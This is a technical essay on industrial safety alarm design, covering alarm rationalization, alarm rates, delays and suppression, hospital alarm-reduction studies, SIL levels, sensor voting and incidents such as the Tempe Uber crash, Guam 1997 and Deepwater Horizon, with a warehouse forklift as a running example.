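Process plants use a formal procedure called alarm rationalization to decide which signals should be alarms. Its two main references are ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of Publication 191 from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA).

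The main rule of alarm review follows from the definition of an alarm. Siemens (2021), in a paper on ISA-18.2, explains that a signal should not be configured as an alarm if the operator doesn't need to respond to it. For each remaining alarm, reviewers document the cause, consequence, corrective action and time available to respond, according to the safety consultancy exida. A signal that fails this review can still go into a log, where a technician may later find a pattern in it.

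For the forklift, the review might produce this table:

| Signal | Likely cause | If nobody responds | Response and time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the outer zone | person, rack post or wrap | the truck slows, and stops if the object enters the inner zone | none possible in two seconds | log entry |
| Truck stationary for over a minute | snagged wrap or a fallen box | the aisle stays blocked | clear the aisle within ten minutes | low-priority alarm |
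| Battery at 65 °C | blocked fan or failing cell | damage, possibly a fire | switch the truck off within ten minutes | high-priority alarm |
| Scanner window getting dirty | dust | more needless stops | clean it by the end of the shift | maintenance job |

The change in the first row removes an alarm that the supervisor has been getting. If the outer zone begins 4 m ahead and the inner zone 1.8 m ahead, the truck crosses the gap in about two seconds. The supervisor needs 20 seconds to check the camera picture, and so could hardly ever have acted on the alarm in time, even though it looked like an extra layer of protection.

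The response time also determines where the limit should be. Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation* puts the alarm limit after the consequence, the corrective action and the response time in its list of steps. Suppose that the battery suffers damage at 70 °C, that a fault heats it by half a degree a minute, and that someone needs ten minutes to reach the truck and switch it off. The alarm must then sound at

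70 − 0.5 × 10 = 65 °C

or earlier. A limit of 68 °C would produce fewer alarms, but each would leave only four minutes.

Each alarm also gets a priority during the review, and people tend to set it too high. In the records that Hills analysed, the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the recommended limit. If half the alarms on a screen are marked high-priority, the supervisor can't use the label to decide which to answer first.

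### How many alarms one person can handle

ISA-18.2, EEMUA 191 and IEC 62682 suggest that one operator can manage at most about 12 new alarms an hour over the long term, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering. A common target for comfortable work is about six an hour. The supervisor of five trucks in the earlier example, whose detector was wrong on 2% of safe checks, received 36 an hour, three times the maximum.

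The figure of 12 comes largely from the experience of the companies on the committees that wrote these documents. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management*, a forum post, points to a similar range, citing an unnamed study in which operators were overloaded when they had to answer 20 or more alarms an hour while making more than 14 control adjustments. Both numbers come from control rooms, where an alarm may take minutes to investigate. A supervisor may manage more if a glance at a camera picture is enough to check an alarm, but will manage fewer if each check means walking to the truck.

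An hourly average can also hide short bursts of alarms. Ninety-six alarms in an eight-hour shift average exactly 12 an hour, even if they all arrive within ten minutes of a network failure. IChemE, the British chemical engineers' institution, uses the term "alarm flood" for alarms that arrive faster than the operator can effectively manage. A common threshold is more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The warehouse should therefore track the number of alarms in the busiest ten minutes as well as the hourly average. For a network failure, one alarm reading "five trucks offline" can replace five separate ones.

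### Delay, deadband and context

Many needless alarms remain even after a good review because measurements cross their limits briefly or repeatedly. Three changes to the logic prevent most of these alarms, but each has a drawback.

A **delay** holds back an alarm until the condition has lasted for a set time. In the table's second row, the supervisor hears an alarm only after the truck has stood still for a minute, so wrap that falls back after a few seconds no longer triggers one. This delay removes no protection because the truck has already stopped. Delaying the stop itself is dangerous. If an object had to stay in the inner zone for 0.3 seconds before the truck braked, the truck would travel 0.45 m farther at 1.5 m/s. The designer would have to lengthen the zone from 1.80 m to 2.25 m, and the longer zone would pick up more wrap.

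The battery alarm can have a one-minute delay only if its limit drops to 64.5 °C. The battery warms by half a degree in that minute, so the lower limit is needed to leave the full ten minutes.

A **deadband** is a gap between the value that starts an alarm and the value that ends it. If the battery hovers around 65 °C and the reading jitters by half a degree, an alarm with a single limit may start and stop dozens of times. With a two-degree deadband, it starts at 65 °C and ends only when the reading falls below 63 °C. This doesn't delay the first warning, but a battery that cools to 63.5 °C and heats up again triggers no new tone. The supervisor may have silenced the original alarm, which is still on the screen.

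**Context-dependent inhibition** suppresses an alarm in situations where it would have no meaning. For example, a truck that stands still for an hour at its charger is not blocking an aisle. Inhibition can delay detection indefinitely, because a real problem stays hidden for as long as the context lasts. The context signal can also be wrong. If the truck's position system places it at the charger while it is standing in front of a fire door, no alarm will sound. Requiring a second signal, such as a charging current, prevents this mistake.

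The designer can also let context change the detection instead of suppressing its result. Near the wrapping machine, the truck could slow to 0.3 m/s. Even with a load, it would then stop within

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3² / (2 × 0.75) = 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12 m

so an inner zone of 0.4 m would leave a good margin. The scanner would ignore film on pallets waiting farther away but would still stop the truck for a worker directly ahead. Driving three metres at this speed takes 10 seconds instead of 2. Since a needless stop lasts 20 seconds, the change saves time if wrap currently stops the truck on more than two passes in five. It would not help with film that hangs right in front of the scanner.

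Whether a delay or a new limit removes more alarms depends on the signal. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) estimated both from a hospital's alarm records:

| Alarm | Lower limit | Reduction from the lower limit | Reduction from a 10-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen | 88% instead of 90% | 30% | 42% |
| Low blood pressure | 75 mmHg instead of 80 | 68% | 11% |
| Slow heartbeat | 35 beats a minute instead of 40 | 8% | 55% |

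A cuff usually measures blood pressure only every few minutes, which may be why waiting ten seconds changes little. Heart rate is measured continuously and can dip for a moment and recover. These estimates are maximums because the records didn't show which patients would have recovered and which would have kept getting worse. The safety of the lower limits is also debatable, according to the study.

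### What happened when hospitals reduced their alarms

A children's hospital at Stanford tried a more careful form of delay. Yang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms*, counted alarms on a heart ward and in an intensive care unit during three four-week periods, one before the change, one after it and one two years later. The study covered 1,509 patients.

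The delay was shorter when the patient's oxygen was lower. An earlier poster by Yang, Su and colleagues (2022), *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Care Provider, Patient and Family Experience*, gives the settings. The monitor waited 60 seconds at 80–89% oxygen, 30 seconds at 70–79% and 15 seconds at 60–69%, and it sounded immediately below 60%. A level that wavers between 79% and 80% could keep restarting both timers, which is presumably why the settings also included a timer for the whole range from 60 to 89%.

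The average number of alarms per monitored patient per day fell by about two thirds in both units, from 25.67 to 8.66 on the heart ward and from 19.11 to 6.20 in intensive care. In the later paper, the medians had fallen by 82% and 75%, and the reduction was still present two years later. Emergency calls and urgent transfers did not increase in either unit. Nurses said they could respond to alarms better, though families did not report better sleep.

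Some of the reduction came from changes other than the delays. The hospital also set the lower limit for breathing rate to zero, which effectively disabled that alarm and left only a separate one for fewer than three breaths a minute. Breathing alarms also fell by almost two thirds. The study had no control group. The first count was in 2019 and the second was during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the patients may have been different. Emergencies are also rare enough that a small increase could have gone unnoticed.

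Philips' *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026), a monitor maker's summary of a 2020 study, reports a similar reduction at another children's hospital. Over three and a half years, first notifications fell from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day, with no increase in emergencies. Staff there also improved the care of the electrodes on patients' skin, which addresses a source of the alarms. They changed limits, delays and paging rules as well, so it isn't clear how much each measure contributed.

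Randomised evidence is harder to find. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, tested the effect of using fewer alarms that sound when a patient gets up from a bed or chair. They randomly assigned 18 wards in Melbourne to reduce or eliminate these alarms, starting in different months. Hospital representatives had agreed beforehand to accept at most two additional falls per 1,000 bed-days.

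With fewer alarms, the best estimate was 0.22 additional falls per 1,000 bed-days, and the upper confidence limit was just within the agreed margin of two. With no alarms, the best estimate was 0.90, but the upper limit was 3.68, so an unacceptable increase remained possible. Many wards also missed their alarm targets. Those assigned to eliminate alarms had none in 29 of 45 monthly counts.

People reviewing these alarms might have predicted that they prevent few falls. Pu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that nurses who weren't already in the room took 65 seconds on average to arrive, and a person can fall in much less time.

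Fewer alarms are useful only if people respond better to the ones that remain. A project report from AHRQ (2024), the US agency for healthcare research, found that staff responded faster to simulated critical alarms after a hospital reduced its notifications. In *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (2025), Ron, Barnett and colleagues found much less effect when an Israeli hospital let nurses set alarm limits. Most nurses said they were more confident setting them, but the share of alarms that got any response rose only from 65% to 69% in children's intensive care and stayed at 50% in the adult unit.

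*Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviews projects to reduce noise and alarms, and reports varying benefits and little direct evidence of how the changes affect the surveillance of patients. A warehouse that reduces its alarms should therefore also measure how long it takes someone to reach a truck that really needs help.

### Hidden failures and safety integrity levels

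A better alarm system doesn't help if the stop itself has failed without anyone noticing. The probability of failure on demand depends on how often a part fails dangerously without any sign, and on how soon a test finds the failure. Let λ be the rate of such hidden failures and T the time between tests. Just after a successful test, the chance that the part has failed is close to zero. It grows to about λT just before the next test, so the average is about

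λT / 2

Suppose a stop has one hidden dangerous failure every 50 years on average, so its failure rate λ is 0.02 per year. If it is tested once a year, its average probability of failure on demand is approximately λT/2 = 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, where T is the time between tests in years. With monthly tests, it is about 0.0008. This approximation holds if λT is well below 1, every test finds every hidden failure, and someone repairs each failure immediately. Any time the stop spends bypassed increases the probability further.

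The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into **safety integrity levels** (SILs) by their probability of failure on demand if they have to act no more than once a year, and by their rate of dangerous failures per hour if they have to act more often.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
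| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

In the middle column, monthly tests would move the example from SIL 1 into the range of SIL 3, though a real SIL 3 rating also requires a suitable design and development process. The middle column doesn't apply to a scanner that has to stop a truck several times a day. If the scanner fails on Monday morning, someone may step in front of the truck that afternoon, weeks before the monthly test.

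The right-hand column applies to the scanner. One failure in 50 years is about 0.0000023 failures per hour, which is SIL 1, and monthly tests don't change that. A hidden failure must be detected within minutes or seconds, so the safety controller continuously compares its two channels and checks the contactors before every start.

### Combining several sensors

A scanner that works perfectly can still miss a hazard, such as a dark trouser leg that reflects too little light. Adding sensors can reduce both misses and false trips, depending on the **voting** rule, which sets how many sensors must agree before the truck stops.

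Suppose each sensor misses 1% of hazards and trips falsely in 0.1% of operating hours, and the sensors fail independently of each other. If either of two sensors can stop the truck, it misses a hazard only when both do:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

False trips double, because each sensor adds its own. If two out of three sensors must agree, the truck misses a hazard when at least two of them do:

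3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

A false trip now requires two false signals at about the same time. Even if we count any two within the same hour, this happens in 0.0003% of hours, or about once in 55 years for a truck that runs 6,000 hours a year.

But as with the two channels of the stop path, a single cause, such as fog or a power dip, can affect all the sensors. If 5% of each sensor's misses have such a shared cause, the shared part is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, and no voting rule can remove it. The other 0.0095 is still independent. With either of two sensors the result is

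0.0005 + 0.0095² ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06%

and with two out of three

0.0005 + 3 × 0.0095² ≈ 0.0008, or 0.08%

| Rule for stopping | Hazards missed, independent sensors | Hazards missed, 5% shared | Independent false trips in 6,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% | 6 |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 0.06% | 12 |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 1.94% | 0.006 |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.02 |

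A small proportion of shared errors makes the pair of sensors about six times worse, and most of the pair's remaining errors are shared. Adding more sensors of the same type would therefore help very little. Pairing different kinds of sensors, such as a radar and a laser scanner, would help more because fewer causes affect both.

Two-out-of-three voting looks like the best compromise when false trips come from faults in individual sensors. If all three sensors are laser scanners, it won't prevent stops caused by the plastic wrap, because each scanner will correctly detect it. Requiring a radar to confirm what the scanner detects would filter out most of the wrap, since thin plastic reflects little radar. But under this "both of two" rule, the truck would miss twice as many hazards as with the scanner alone.

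### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a backup operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

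The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next four seconds, the software classified her several times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

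At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent, but it did not brake for the next second. Uber had introduced this delay, which it called "action suppression," because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard, or the operator time to take over. But the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

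When the delay ended, the software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. In that case it was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard to soften the impact. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

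A rough calculation gives an idea of what the lost second could have been worth. When the emergency began, the car was moving at about 19.3 m/s and had about 22 m to go. Braking immediately at 7 m/s², the software's limit, would have reduced its speed at impact to

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s

which is about 18 mph (29 km/h). This is optimistic. Brakes take time to build up force, and the software was also limited in how quickly it could increase the braking. Under that second limit, braking throughout the last 1.2 seconds would have taken off only about 8 mph. Removing the suppression alone would therefore have achieved little.

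The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulation of the crash, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the factory system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB concluded that switching it off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

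### Suppressing a response and improving detection

Uber's action suppression delayed the response to every emergency, real or false, without making the software better at recognising pedestrians. The delay can filter out false alarms that disappear within a second, but it also postpones the response to real hazards by just as long. In Tempe, it used up five sixths of the time left before impact once the software had recognised the danger. Better detection separates real hazards from false ones earlier, so it can reduce false alarms and leave more time to brake.

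Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. When Uber simulated the crash with the updated software, the car recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided her. Uber ran this simulation itself, on a crash it already knew about, but the four additional seconds are far more than the one second lost to suppression.

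Uber also shortened the suppression period step by step, checking the effect, and finally removed it. It let the software brake harder and sooner, even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. Engineers moved the radars to different frequencies and set priorities between the two braking systems, so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber reported no increase in false hard braking, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

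Designers of driverless taxis can't rely on a driver to handle emergencies. Waymo's safety reports describe cars that combine lidar (a laser scanner), radar and cameras, with a separate collision-avoidance system that can stop the car if the main one misses an obstacle. This resembles the "either of two" rule, which misses few hazards but adds false trips, so each system has to be good at telling hazards from harmless objects.

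The car can also respond in steps, starting before it has identified an object. Slowing gently at that point shortens the braking distance if the object is a hazard and adds a second or two to the trip if it is harmless. The forklift already does this in its outer zone. The designer can put checks and short delays there, as long as the forklift slows down in the meantime, and let the inner zone stop it without waiting for confirmation.

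## Silencing an alarm while the protection stays on

Some nuisance alarms remain even after a careful alarm review, and the people who hear them will look for a way to stop the noise. If the only switch they find also turns off the scanner, they will use it. Silencing, suppression and bypass therefore need separate controls, permissions and indications.

On the forklift system, the silence button should be on the supervisor's screen, and its command should go only to the program that plays the tone. That program receives messages from the safety controller but cannot send any back, so neither pressing the button nor a fault in the program can keep the brake from engaging. The rules that suppress an alarm in certain situations should go in a settings file that the supervisor can read but only a named engineer can change. Bypassing the protection itself should require a key and a visit to the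 truck.

The permissions differ because the mistakes have different consequences. A supervisor who silences the wrong alarm can still see a red icon on the screen. A badly chosen suppression rule can hide a problem for months, and a bypass can lead to an injury within a minute.

Silenced alarms, suppressed alarms and bypasses need different indications because different people need to see them. For a silenced alarm, a crossed-out loudspeaker next to the icon is enough. A suppressed alarm has no icon, so the supervisor needs a separate list of the alarms currently suppressed. People in the aisle never see the screen, so a bypass needs a lamp on the truck.

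Aviation, medicine and the process industries have each worked out rules for silencing and suppression, and they solve somewhat different problems.

### Aircraft: out of reach of habit

The US rule on cockpit alerts in large aircraft, the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, makes it easy to silence a single occurrence of an alert but hard to silence the alert beyond that. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example as a tone and a flashing light. The crew must be able to acknowledge each occurrence and end these cues, except where a cue has to be continuous. The FAA's guidance accepts a lit switch that a pilot reaches forward and presses. The switch can be this easy to reach because it ends the cues for one occurrence only, and a new occurrence triggers them again.

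The harder kind, in paragraph (d) of the rule, covers alerts caused by a failure of the alerting function, such as a horn that won't stop. If the noise interferes with flying the aircraft safely, the crew must have a way to suppress it, but the control must not be so easy to reach that someone could operate it "inadvertently or by habitual reflexive action". A pilot who has pressed the same button many times may press it again before reading the message. A switch under a cover, or one that takes two steps, makes that less likely.

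The rule also requires a clear and unmistakable indication that the alert has been suppressed. Without it, the crew could take the silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

When the rule was still a draft, Airbus and Embraer asked whether the crew would suppress the whole alert or only its attention-getting part. The FAA answered that it meant only the part that may distract pilots, such as a continuous sound or flashing. Embraer also asked whether one suppression could cover all alerts or just a single event. The FAA left that to each system's design, so one switch could quiet every alert at once. For the forklift, it seems safer to let each suppression cover only a single event.

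The FAA's guidance recommends inhibiting an alert, which means suppressing it before it appears, when the alert could create a hazard by distracting the crew or prompting a response, when the information is unnecessary, or when one higher-level alert can replace several that follow from the same fault. The system can do this automatically for a phase of flight such as takeoff or landing. Late in the takeoff run, for example, a message about a minor fault might lead a crew to brake at a speed where continuing would be safer. The manufacturer should show through analyses and tests that inhibiting the alerts does not reduce safety.

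The system doesn't recognise every unusual situation, so the crew sometimes needs to inhibit an alert by hand. The guidance gives the example of landing with a different flap setting, which would otherwise trigger a landing configuration alert. While an alert is inhibited this way, the cockpit should clearly indicate it. The crew can also clear a message from the display after acknowledging it, but should be able to recall it while the condition lasts.

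Under the same guidance, pulling a circuit breaker is not an acceptable primary means of suppressing a false alert. A breaker cuts power to everything on its circuit, which may include other warnings, so pulling it can disable too much, as the forklift's "disable safety" setting does. An alerting system without power also can't show that it is off. A crew may well pull the breaker anyway if a horn is blaring and there is no proper switch, which is a good reason to provide one.

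An alert must disappear once its condition has ended. Airbus wanted some tolerance for cases where the system lacks the data to tell whether it has. The FAA kept the requirement and explained that if an alert persists because the system has lost its data, the pilot should usually assume the condition still exists. The forklift's screen should follow the same principle. If a truck with a hot battery drops off the network, its icon should stay red.

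These provisions are based on the experience of the FAA and the industry. The 2011 version of the rule mainly covers aircraft types whose makers applied for approval after it took effect. Its most useful idea for other machines is probably to make the button that silences a single occurrence of an alarm easier to reach than one with a lasting effect.

### Hospital monitors: four states instead of ten names

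A nurse may work with several makes of monitor in one shift, and the word on the silence button has not always meant the same thing. IEC 60601-1-8 is the international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment. Har-El's *Subclause 6.8*, an annotated copy of part of the committee's reasoning, lists ten terms that manufacturers had used, among them "silence", "mute", "suspend", "disable", "inhibit" and "off". "Silence" could mean a temporary pause or a permanent state. Some manufacturers applied these terms only to alarms already sounding, and others applied them to every possible alarm. Some used "alarms" to mean only the sound, while others included the lights.

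The committee first tried to describe every variant. Its early drafts had tables with columns for sound, for near and distant visual signals, for present and future alarms, and for alarms that persist or recur. The members could not agree on what to write in the cells, and they concluded that operators would never remember the distinctions anyway. They also wanted names that would survive translation, so they kept two pairs of ordinary words:

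| What stops | Starts again later | Stays off until someone turns it on |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | audio paused | audio off |
| Sound and visual signals | alarm paused | alarm off |

The first row corresponds to silencing and the second to suppression. Each of the four states can apply to one alarm, a group of alarms or the whole system. The display has to show which, because a monitor in "audio off" for low oxygen alone is far less dangerous than one in "audio off" for every alarm.

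The standard permits a global "off" under three conditions, which are reproduced in Har-El's *6.8.3 Global indefinite ALARM SIGNAL inactivation states*. A risk assessment must find it acceptable for the place where the equipment will be used. The equipment must give a reminder signal while the "off" is in effect. Only the responsible organisation, normally the hospital, may enable or disable the function, so a nurse can use a global "off" only if the hospital has enabled it.

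This puts the decision with people who can compare wards. A silent monitor may be acceptable in an operating theatre, where an anaesthetist stands next to the patient and watches it, but it would be dangerous in a single room with the door closed.

The committee considered the symbols even more important than the names, because confusion about whether an alarm is off is a known hazard. According to Har-El's *Subclause 6.8.5*, manufacturers had used the familiar crossed-out bell for all four states. The committee gave "alarm off" a crossed-out triangle. It then worried that an operator who looked for the bell and didn't find it would assume the sound was on, so it allowed both symbols together. A solid cross means off and a dashed cross means paused. The standard also encourages a countdown of the time left in the pause.

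The person who annotated this copy wrote in Hebrew that the dashed cross thoroughly confuses the user, and recommended only single-function keys, not menus or keys that cycle through several states. The criticism of the cross seems fair, since the committee itself was concerned about whether people could make out the dashes on screens with different resolutions. The forklift's screen can avoid the problem by displaying the words "sound off, 3 min left".

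The length of a pause also matters when people change shifts. If a nurse could pause an alarm for longer than the hospital considers appropriate, a colleague might take over the patient without knowing that the monitor was silent. The warehouse has the same problem at every handover, so no pause there should outlast the shift of the person who started it.

### Process plants: shelving

An operator in a chemical plant may be responsible for hundreds of alarms, and some will be faulty on any given day. ISA-18.2, the alarm standard for process plants, distinguishes three ways to hide an alarm from the operator, based on who starts the suppression and what ends it.

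**Shelving** lets an operator suppress an alarm temporarily. If a failing level sensor raises the same alarm every two minutes, the operator might shelve it for half an hour. The alarm moves from the main list to a list of shelved alarms, and the system returns it when the time is up, even if the operator has forgotten it. **Suppression by design** follows rules that engineers programmed in advance, such as the one that keeps a truck at its charger from raising the "truck stationary" alarm, and ends when the conditions for it no longer apply. An alarm that is **out of service** stays suppressed, usually for maintenance, until someone returns it to service.

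These three can fail in different ways. An operator may keep renewing a shelved alarm out of habit, so a half-hour silence lasts a month. The system can count the renewals and create a repair job after the third. Suppression by design hides a real problem when its context signal is wrong, as with the truck that only seemed to be at its charger. Out-of-service status has no timer, so the alarm stays off if the technician finishes the repair and forgets to restore it. That status needs a named owner, a reason, and a date on which someone must check whether it is still necessary.

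The supervisor could shelve the "truck stationary" alarm for one forklift for up to 30 minutes while a mechanic adjusts the wrapping machine. The scanner and the brake would work as before, and the alarm would return on its own. But nobody should be able to shelve an alarm for longer than the time available to respond. The battery alarm leaves only 10 minutes, so if it were shelved for 30, the battery could already be burning when the alarm returned.

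### Guam, 1997

An alarm suppression meant to be temporary can last for years. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 hit high ground about three miles short of Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) describes a ground-based warning system that could have alerted air traffic controllers about a minute before the crash.

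The system compares an aircraft's altitude with the minimum safe altitude and warns the controller with a tone and a message when the aircraft is too low or soon will be. The controller can then warn the pilots. At first it covered a radius of 55 nautical miles around Guam's radar. In 1993, because of frequent nuisance alerts, the FAA prepared new settings that inhibited it out to 54 miles, and these took effect in February 1995. Only a ring one mile wide remained. Its share of the original area was

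(55² − 54²) / 55² = 109 / 3,025 ≈ 3.6%

and it lay at the outer edge, where an aircraft on its way to land should still be high.

The radar kept measuring the aircraft's altitude, but the software raised no low-altitude alert. The system had no automatic function to pull the aircraft up, so with the alert suppressed, the controllers could spot the danger only by watching the screen. A separate ground-proximity warning in the cockpit did work.

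In a simulation with the original settings, the alert sounded 64 seconds before the crash. The airport tower had no working radar display, so the controller at the approach centre would have had to pass the warning to the tower, which would then have passed it to the crew. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds would have been enough for the controllers to relay the warning and for the crew to avoid the hill.

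That conclusion may be a little optimistic, because the people involved missed other signs. The approach controller was supposed to keep watching the flight after handing it over, but did not. A second radar system showed him a silent warning from six seconds before the impact until at least 23 seconds after it, and he didn't notice. In the cockpit, the first officer dismissed an automatic "sink rate" warning by saying "sink rate okay". Still, a tone can reach a controller who is looking elsewhere, and a message from the tower might have been harder to dismiss than an automatic callout.

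The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the accident was the captain's handling of the approach and the other crew members' failure to check it. It also found that the FAA contributed by intentionally inhibiting the warning system and failing to manage it.

Guam's warning system remained inhibited for two and a half years, although several people had opportunities to notice. According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), local, regional and technical staff had reportedly agreed on the change as a stopgap, but nobody could find a document recording the agreement. An inspection in July 1995 noted the inhibition as information, which required no follow-up. A new software version kept the setting in 1996. The next inspection, in April 1997, didn't mention the inhibition.

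After the crash, the FAA restored the system in 17 days by adjusting its settings. About 18 nuisance alarms a day remained, which most control rooms could manage. This suggests that the FAA could have repaired the system years earlier instead of suppressing it. If the software had made the suppression expire, somebody would have had to make that choice again. When the FAA checked its other sites, it found a system in North Carolina that nobody had adapted to a new radar, and test flights at 23 sites revealed an inhibited area in South Carolina that nobody had known about.

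### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing eleven people. The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) found that some gas detectors had been inoperable or in what the crew called "inhibited" mode, in which a detector reported gas to the control panel but sounded no alarm.

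Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that the rig's managers wanted this setting to keep false alarms from waking the crew at three in the morning (Claims Journal, 2010). He said it had been in place for a year, according to PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010). *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, from the maritime news site gCaptain, defends the practice for places where false alarms are likely, such as a welding shop or a cabin with a steamy shower. It points out that the bridge could still see the alarm and that only the general alarm, which alerts everyone on board, no longer sounded automatically.

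The setting silenced the alarm for the officers on the bridge, who could still see it on the display, but suppressed it for workers elsewhere on the rig, who got no alarm. The managers had a good reason to let workers sleep, but the setting also took the warning away from those who were awake.

The automatic protection was also weak. The detectors at the ventilation inlets could raise an alarm on the bridge, but the US Coast Guard found that they were not set to shut down the engines or stop outside air from flowing into the engine rooms. Someone on the bridge had to do that by hand. The engines also power the thrusters that hold such a rig over its well, which may be why the decision was left to people. But the bridge crew had no training or procedures for deciding when to shut the engines down, and nobody did so when several gas alarms came in.

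The Coast Guard thinks an immediate shutdown might have avoided or delayed the explosions in the engine area. It lists the bypassed gas alarms and automatic shutdown systems among the failings that made the disaster harder to prevent or limit, but doesn't call them the cause. The *Deepwater Horizon Marine Casualty Investigation Report* (2011), by the Maritime Administrator of the Republic of the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered, attributes the accident to a loss of control over the well, and its main conclusions don't mention the alarm setting. Neither investigator was completely detached, since the Coast Guard had criticised the Marshall Islands' oversight of the rig, but their reports don't contradict each other on this point.

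It is hard to say how many lives the general alarm could have saved. WBUR's *Worker* (2010) reports that Williams thought a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *technician for deepwater horizon testifies that warning system disabled usa* reports that Transocean, the rig's owner, responded with statements from crew members who had heard alarms. The people who died were last seen on or near the drill floor or in the mud pits, where the rig stored its drilling fluid. The drilling crew had already reported trouble with the well, so an alarm would have told them little. Others might have got away if the alarm had warned them early enough.

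A different design could have let people sleep without disconnecting the alarm. In *Deepwater Horizon alarms were switched off 'to help workers sleep'*, an internet discussion, someone who claims to have worked on both that rig and an older one says the older rig's crew had two minutes to acknowledge an alarm before the general alarm sounded. The post adds that false alarms were rare there and that there was usually no reason to inhibit anything. It is anonymous and contradicts the Coast Guard about the engine shutdown, so it is poor evidence about either rig. The design is still worth considering because one person on duty deals with the false alarms, and everyone else wakes up only if that person doesn't respond.

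Two minutes is a long time when gas is spreading, though. The wait could be 30 seconds when one detector finds gas, and zero when a second one does too. Steam from a shower would then disturb only the officer on duty, while a gas cloud moving across the deck would wake everyone.

### Alarms that nobody can silence

A loud, continuous tone makes it harder to think and talk just when people need to do both. If the forklift has trapped someone, the colleague kneeling next to the truck has to hear whether the person answers, and the supervisor has to speak to the ambulance service. That is a reason not to make every serious alarm impossible to silence, though a designer might want to after Guam and Deepwater Horizon.

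The FAA's rule supports this objection, since it requires a means to suppress a failed alert that interferes with flying. An audible alarm also doesn't guarantee a response. Flight 801's crew heard a series of callouts from the ground-proximity system and carried on with the landing checklist. The NTSB calculated that if the crew had broken off the approach at the "minimums" callout, 12 seconds before impact, the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet (140 m). On Deepwater Horizon, the bridge received the alarms, but the crew had no procedure for responding to them.

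If an alarm has no silence button, someone is also likely to tape over its loudspeaker or cut its wire, and then it won't sound in the next emergency. A button that silences the alarm for two minutes protects against this.

A person under stress can silence an alarm, turn to something else and forget about the alarm. The person who silences it also may not be the one in danger. If a truck's brake fails on a ramp, the siren may annoy a supervisor at a desk, but the worker at the bottom of the ramp needs it.

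It therefore makes sense to let people silence nearly every sound for a short time, but never to let them turn off the display or the protective stop. The only sound they should not be able to silence is an alarm that warns people to get out of the way and ends by itself when the danger is over, such as the siren on a truck that keeps rolling after a stop command. That siren will rarely last more than a few seconds, so it has little time to distract anyone.

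### Silencing rights for the forklift

How long a silence may last depends on how much time the response needs. In the alarm review, the battery alarm at 65 °C left exactly the ten minutes that the response needs before damage at 70 °C. If the supervisor silences the tone for two minutes and then forgets it, only eight minutes remain when it returns. To allow for this, the alarm has to sound at

70 − 0.5 × (10 + 2) = 64 °C

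or earlier. The price is a slightly more sensitive alarm. With a five-minute silence, the limit would have to drop to 62.5 °C, which a healthy battery might reach on a hot afternoon.

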